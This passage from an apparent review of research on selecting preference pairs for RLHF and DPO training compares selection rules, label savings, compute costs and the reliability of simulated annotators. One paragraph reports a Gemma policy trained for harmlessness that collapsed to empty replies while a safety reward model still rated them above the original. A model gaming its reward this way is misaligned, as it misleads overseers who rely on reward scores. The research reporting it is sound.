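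The researchers built a dataset with each of nine selection rules, then used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each model's score improved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, which started at 0.506. The reward model's score comes from a test of how well it ranks replies, and started at 0.290.

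| Rule | Pair it selects | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random replies and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after the annotator has scored every reply | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Replies from a large and a very small Qwen model, assuming that the large one wins | +0.137 | +0.100 |
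| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | The top replies in two random draws of plausible scores | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The reply with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | The top reply in one random draw and the bottom reply in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

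The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, the purest form of uncertainty selection, was clearly worse than random selection for training policies. For reward models it was 0.019 better, which is just within the noise.

When the test was repeated on three other collections of prompts, InfoMax produced worse policies than random selection on all three. Its reward models were slightly better on two collections but clearly worse on the largest, where InfoMax gained 0.306 and random selection gained 0.360.

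DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two new rules in the study, select pairs with large predicted gaps. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly with additional pairs, and the rules' advantage over random selection is less certain for these models. Over five repeat runs, reward models averaged +0.277 with DRTS and +0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random selection. Policies averaged +0.114 and +0.101, more than twice the random result.

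The annotator's scores help to explain the differences:

| Rule | Average score of winning replies | Average score of losing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 |

InfoMax mostly picked replies from small, old models. These models sometimes write good replies but often fail, so their scores are hard to predict, whereas the large models reliably write good replies. As a result, DPO trained the policy to favour replies that were worse than the average randomly chosen reply. Double Thompson Sampling found excellent replies but compared them with other excellent replies, so the policy had little to learn from the difference.

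DeltaQwen trained the best policy without any annotation. It is a poor way to train a reward model, probably because its pairs always come from the same two models. Still, a firm that only wants to run DPO on ordinary tasks should try a method this cheap before paying for comparisons.

The advantage of large gaps also depends on the training method. With SimPO, another method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, random selection gained 0.166, DRTS 0.181 and DeltaUCB 0.175. Repeat runs of SimPO had a standard deviation of 0.015, so these differences could be due to chance. However, random selection needed a large dataset to do this well, while DRTS and DeltaUCB got close to their best results with far fewer comparisons.

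Generating 30 replies to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for the selection. The method therefore makes most sense when annotation costs much more than computing.

### Sending only some prompts to the annotator

*AERO* first selects prompts. In each round, the current policy writes 20 replies to each of 128 prompts. Each of 20 reward estimates then votes for the best reply to each prompt, and the entropy of these votes is the prompt's disagreement score. The algorithm looks for the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones, and sends only the prompts above it to the annotator.

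For these prompts, the annotator compares a promising reply with the rival whose chances against it are most uncertain. For the others, the algorithm takes the pair whose winner the reward estimates predict with the most certainty and labels it with their average prediction. It discards a pair if the individual estimates are close to a tie, typically giving each reply a 29% to 71% chance of winning.

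The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO. The reward model trains only on the annotator's labels, since it would otherwise train on its own mistakes.

The researchers compared this with three other methods. Online DPO asks the annotator about every prompt and uses two fresh replies without ranking them. COPO adds a bonus for unfamiliar replies. SEA, the closest earlier method, selects uncertain pairs and labels some pairs with its own reward model, but doesn't use disagreement to choose prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates against replies from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of annotator labels in brackets.

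| Method | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its final win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only for the Qwen model. The results for the largest model come from a single run. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, that model scored 17.2% with AERO, 17.7% with online DPO and 17.0% without training, after correction for style and with overlapping margins of error.

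The researchers also tested whether the choice of prompts mattered, using the smaller Llama model. They sent the same share of prompts to the annotator but picked them at random, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Averaged over three runs, selecting prompts by disagreement gave a higher win rate than random selection at every number of labels. This is better evidence for selection than the comparison with online DPO, because online DPO also lacks the 20 candidate replies and the machine labels.

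AERO could probably save more labels. When the researchers sent a fixed 15% of prompts to the annotator, again choosing those with the most disagreement, the policy beat its starting version 66.2% of the time after 10,400 labels. The standard version won between 63.8% and 64.6% of the time after about 27,000. The 15% version ran only once, so its higher win rate may be luck, but it used less than half as many labels. However, a firm would have to experiment to find the right share for each project.

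The researchers checked 6,381 of the machine labels against the annotator's, and 76.4% agreed. Nearly a quarter were therefore wrong, although the algorithm had chosen these pairs because its confidence in them was high.

Using fewer labels required more computing. For the smaller Llama model, a run took about 27 hours with AERO and 11 hours with online DPO.

### When random selection did as well or better

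Oh and colleagues used online DPO for both random and active selection, with the same number of labels and training steps. They trained policies to be harmless, to be helpful and to follow general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task.

The active rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's replies have the highest entropy, which means that the policy spreads its probability over many different replies. From these prompts, it then takes the pairs of replies with the largest gap in β ln(π/π_ref), which DPO uses in place of a reward from a separate model.

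The table shows how often each trained policy beat its starting version when a GPT-5 model was both the annotator and the judge.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama, 3 billion | GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen, 1.7 billion | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2 billion | GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
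| General instructions | Qwen, 7 billion | GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen, 7 billion | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen, 7 billion | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection had the higher win rate in all six cases. With reward models as judges, the results were more even, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge.

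Win rates can also be misleading. In one run, the Gemma policy was trained to be harmless using a safety reward model. Its average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero, and after 500 steps all 16 replies in a sample were empty. The reward model still scored them higher than the starting model's replies more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

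On these benchmarks, active selection sometimes prevented large drops in the Gemma model's scores. With the safety reward model, the policy lost an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection and nothing under active selection. With a weak general reward model as the judge, the losses were 12.4 and 0.4 points. Results under random selection varied greatly between runs because some collapsed and others did not, and each condition had only three runs.

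This protection wasn't reliable. Gemma lost more than 9 points under both methods on general instructions with a stronger reward model as the judge. With the weak reward model on the same task, the Llama policy lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels, but it matters less when people do, since a single comparison of draft replies can take an annotator five minutes.

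### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, which never collects comparisons from an improved policy. *AERO*'s saving of about half is relative to online DPO, which does. Oh and colleagues compared two ways of picking pairs within online DPO, so their random baseline also used fresh replies. But a strong baseline can't fully explain the disagreement, because selection also beat the closest random controls in *AERO* and in the study by Asghari and colleagues.

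The results also depend on which models write the replies. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* limited the candidates to the 15 largest models, the policy's gain with DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. A rule that selects pairs with large quality gaps needs some bad replies. Replies from a single policy probably differ less in quality than replies from 30 models, so such a rule may gain little when all the replies are on-policy. Uncertain pairs may be better when they come from one policy, because the selection cannot favour replies from weak outside models.

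The studies also use different measures of uncertainty. Three measure disagreement between reward estimates, which more labels can reduce. Oh and colleagues' first step measures the entropy of the policy's replies, or how varied they are. A request for a birthday poem has high entropy because the policy could write thousands of different poems, even if people already like the ones it writes. Their formula also sums the uncertainty over all the tokens in a reply, so it tends to favour prompts that need long replies. Their result is therefore weak evidence against selection by committee.

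This still leaves the contrast between the first two studies unexplained. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm and InfoMax both select pairs for which an ensemble's predictions are uncertain, but the algorithm beat random selection while InfoMax trained worse policies. The difference most likely comes from what happens to a pair after the annotator labels it.

In Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, labels train the reward model, whose predictions train the policy. For every 64 comparisons, the policy trains on 256 pairs, of which the annotator saw only 64. The rest combine replies with high and low predicted rewards, including replies to 64 new prompts that nobody labels. The reward model thus learns from uncertain pairs, while the policy learns mostly from pairs with a clear gap in predicted reward. With InfoMax, by contrast, DPO trains the policy directly on the uncertain pairs.

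The other results fit this explanation fairly well. InfoMax did much better at training reward models than at training policies. AERO trains its policy on uncertain pairs, but it first removes those that look like near-ties and adds pairs with a confident prediction. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model. It improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online version with a reward model.

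Results also depend on whether the model that chooses the data is the one that trains on it. DRTS and the second step of Oh and colleagues' rule both pick pairs with a large predicted gap, yet only DRTS did well. DRTS uses a separate reward model to choose pairs for a policy that hasn't trained on any comparisons. That policy starts equal to the reference model, so every pair initially has the same weight, 0.5, in its updates.

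Oh and colleagues use the policy being trained to select its own training pairs. A large gap between the policy's implicit rewards for two replies means it has already learned to favour one of them. If the gap is 3 and the annotator agrees with the policy, the gradient update has a weight of only 0.05, so the policy learns a lot from such a pair only when the annotator disagrees. At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so all the gaps are zero and the rule cannot rank the pairs.

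None of the four studies tested this combined explanation directly. A good test would train two policies on the same uncertain pairs of on-policy replies, one with DPO and the other through a reward model. Until someone runs that test, a firm that uses a reward model has more reason to select uncertain pairs than one that trains its assistant with DPO alone.

### What human annotators could change

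Simulated annotators are least reliable on close comparisons, which many selection rules are designed to pick. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of replies in each language. When neither the person nor the AI judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. They disagreed mostly about whether a pair was a tie. A simulated annotator may therefore be good enough to test DRTS, which selects pairs with clear gaps, but less suitable for InfoMax.

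The simulated annotators were also more consistent than people. AERO's simulated annotator always picks the reply with the higher score, even if the difference is tiny, so one label is enough to show which reply it rates higher. With human labels, a firm would need about 270 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time if only 55% of people preferred the better reply, but only three if 90% did. AERO's filter removes many close pairs, but at the filter's cutoff, where 71% of people would prefer one reply, a single human label would still favour the other 29% of the time.

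Asghari and colleagues' annotator was more realistic. It turned the difference between two scores into a probability and used that to choose at random, so pairs with similar scores got noisy labels. But its noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the same formula the reward model assumes. People can make other kinds of errors, such as missing a false promise in a draft or always preferring the longer draft.

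Such errors may also change during the day. Researchers usually assume that each pair has a stable probability of one reply winning, and that disagreement is noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the alternative that the annotator's state affects the labels. For instance, a tired annotator might start to favour whichever reply is easier to read, and more labels from tired annotators would not correct this. Preference data often include timestamps, so a firm can check whether choices change towards the end of a shift.

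Active selection removes the easy comparisons, which could worsen annotators' fatigue and make each comparison slower. Suppose selection halves the number of comparisons, but the remaining ones take seven minutes on average instead of five. The firm then saves 30% of the annotators' time, not 50%. At ten minutes per comparison, it saves nothing. The four studies count labels, so they can't show this effect.

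Delay looks like a smaller problem, at least with small models. AERO's run with the smaller Llama model took 27 hours for 500 rounds, or about three minutes per round, and each round used an average of 55 annotator labels. Ten people who need five minutes per comparison would take about 27 minutes to label a round. Waiting three minutes for each new batch would make the project take about 12% longer. A much larger model would need more time per round, unless the firm also used more computing power.

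Another weakness is that the same simulated annotator often supplied both the labels and the evaluation. This was true of the win rates reported by Asghari and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, and of AERO's control experiment. An algorithm that learns the annotator's quirks faster will look more efficient on such a test, even if people don't share those quirks. AERO's AlpacaEval 2 results avoid this problem because a different model judged them. ActiveUltraFeedback also used separate benchmarks, but its annotator agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time in a validation test.

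Testing on comparisons that have already been labelled partly solves this problem. Zhao and Jun report that their selection rules needed fewer labels than existing methods on real-world preference datasets. If people made the labels, the test includes their ordinary mistakes and disagreements. But it can't show whether the selected comparisons tire annotators, and it has no labels for the new replies that a policy generates during training.

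There seems to be no comparable test with paid annotators yet. *AERO* leaves real human feedback to future work, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* expresses the hope of adding an interface for human annotation. *CoAct* (2026), which combines AI labels with selected labels from an annotator, reports better results than earlier active methods, but only on reasoning tasks with objective answers, where people have less to disagree about.

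A firm could run the missing experiment on its own assistant. The firm would have the current policy write several replies to each message, give half of the annotators random pairs of replies and the other half selected pairs, and stop both groups after the same number of paid hours. Other people would then compare the two assistants trained on each group's labels, without knowing which was which.
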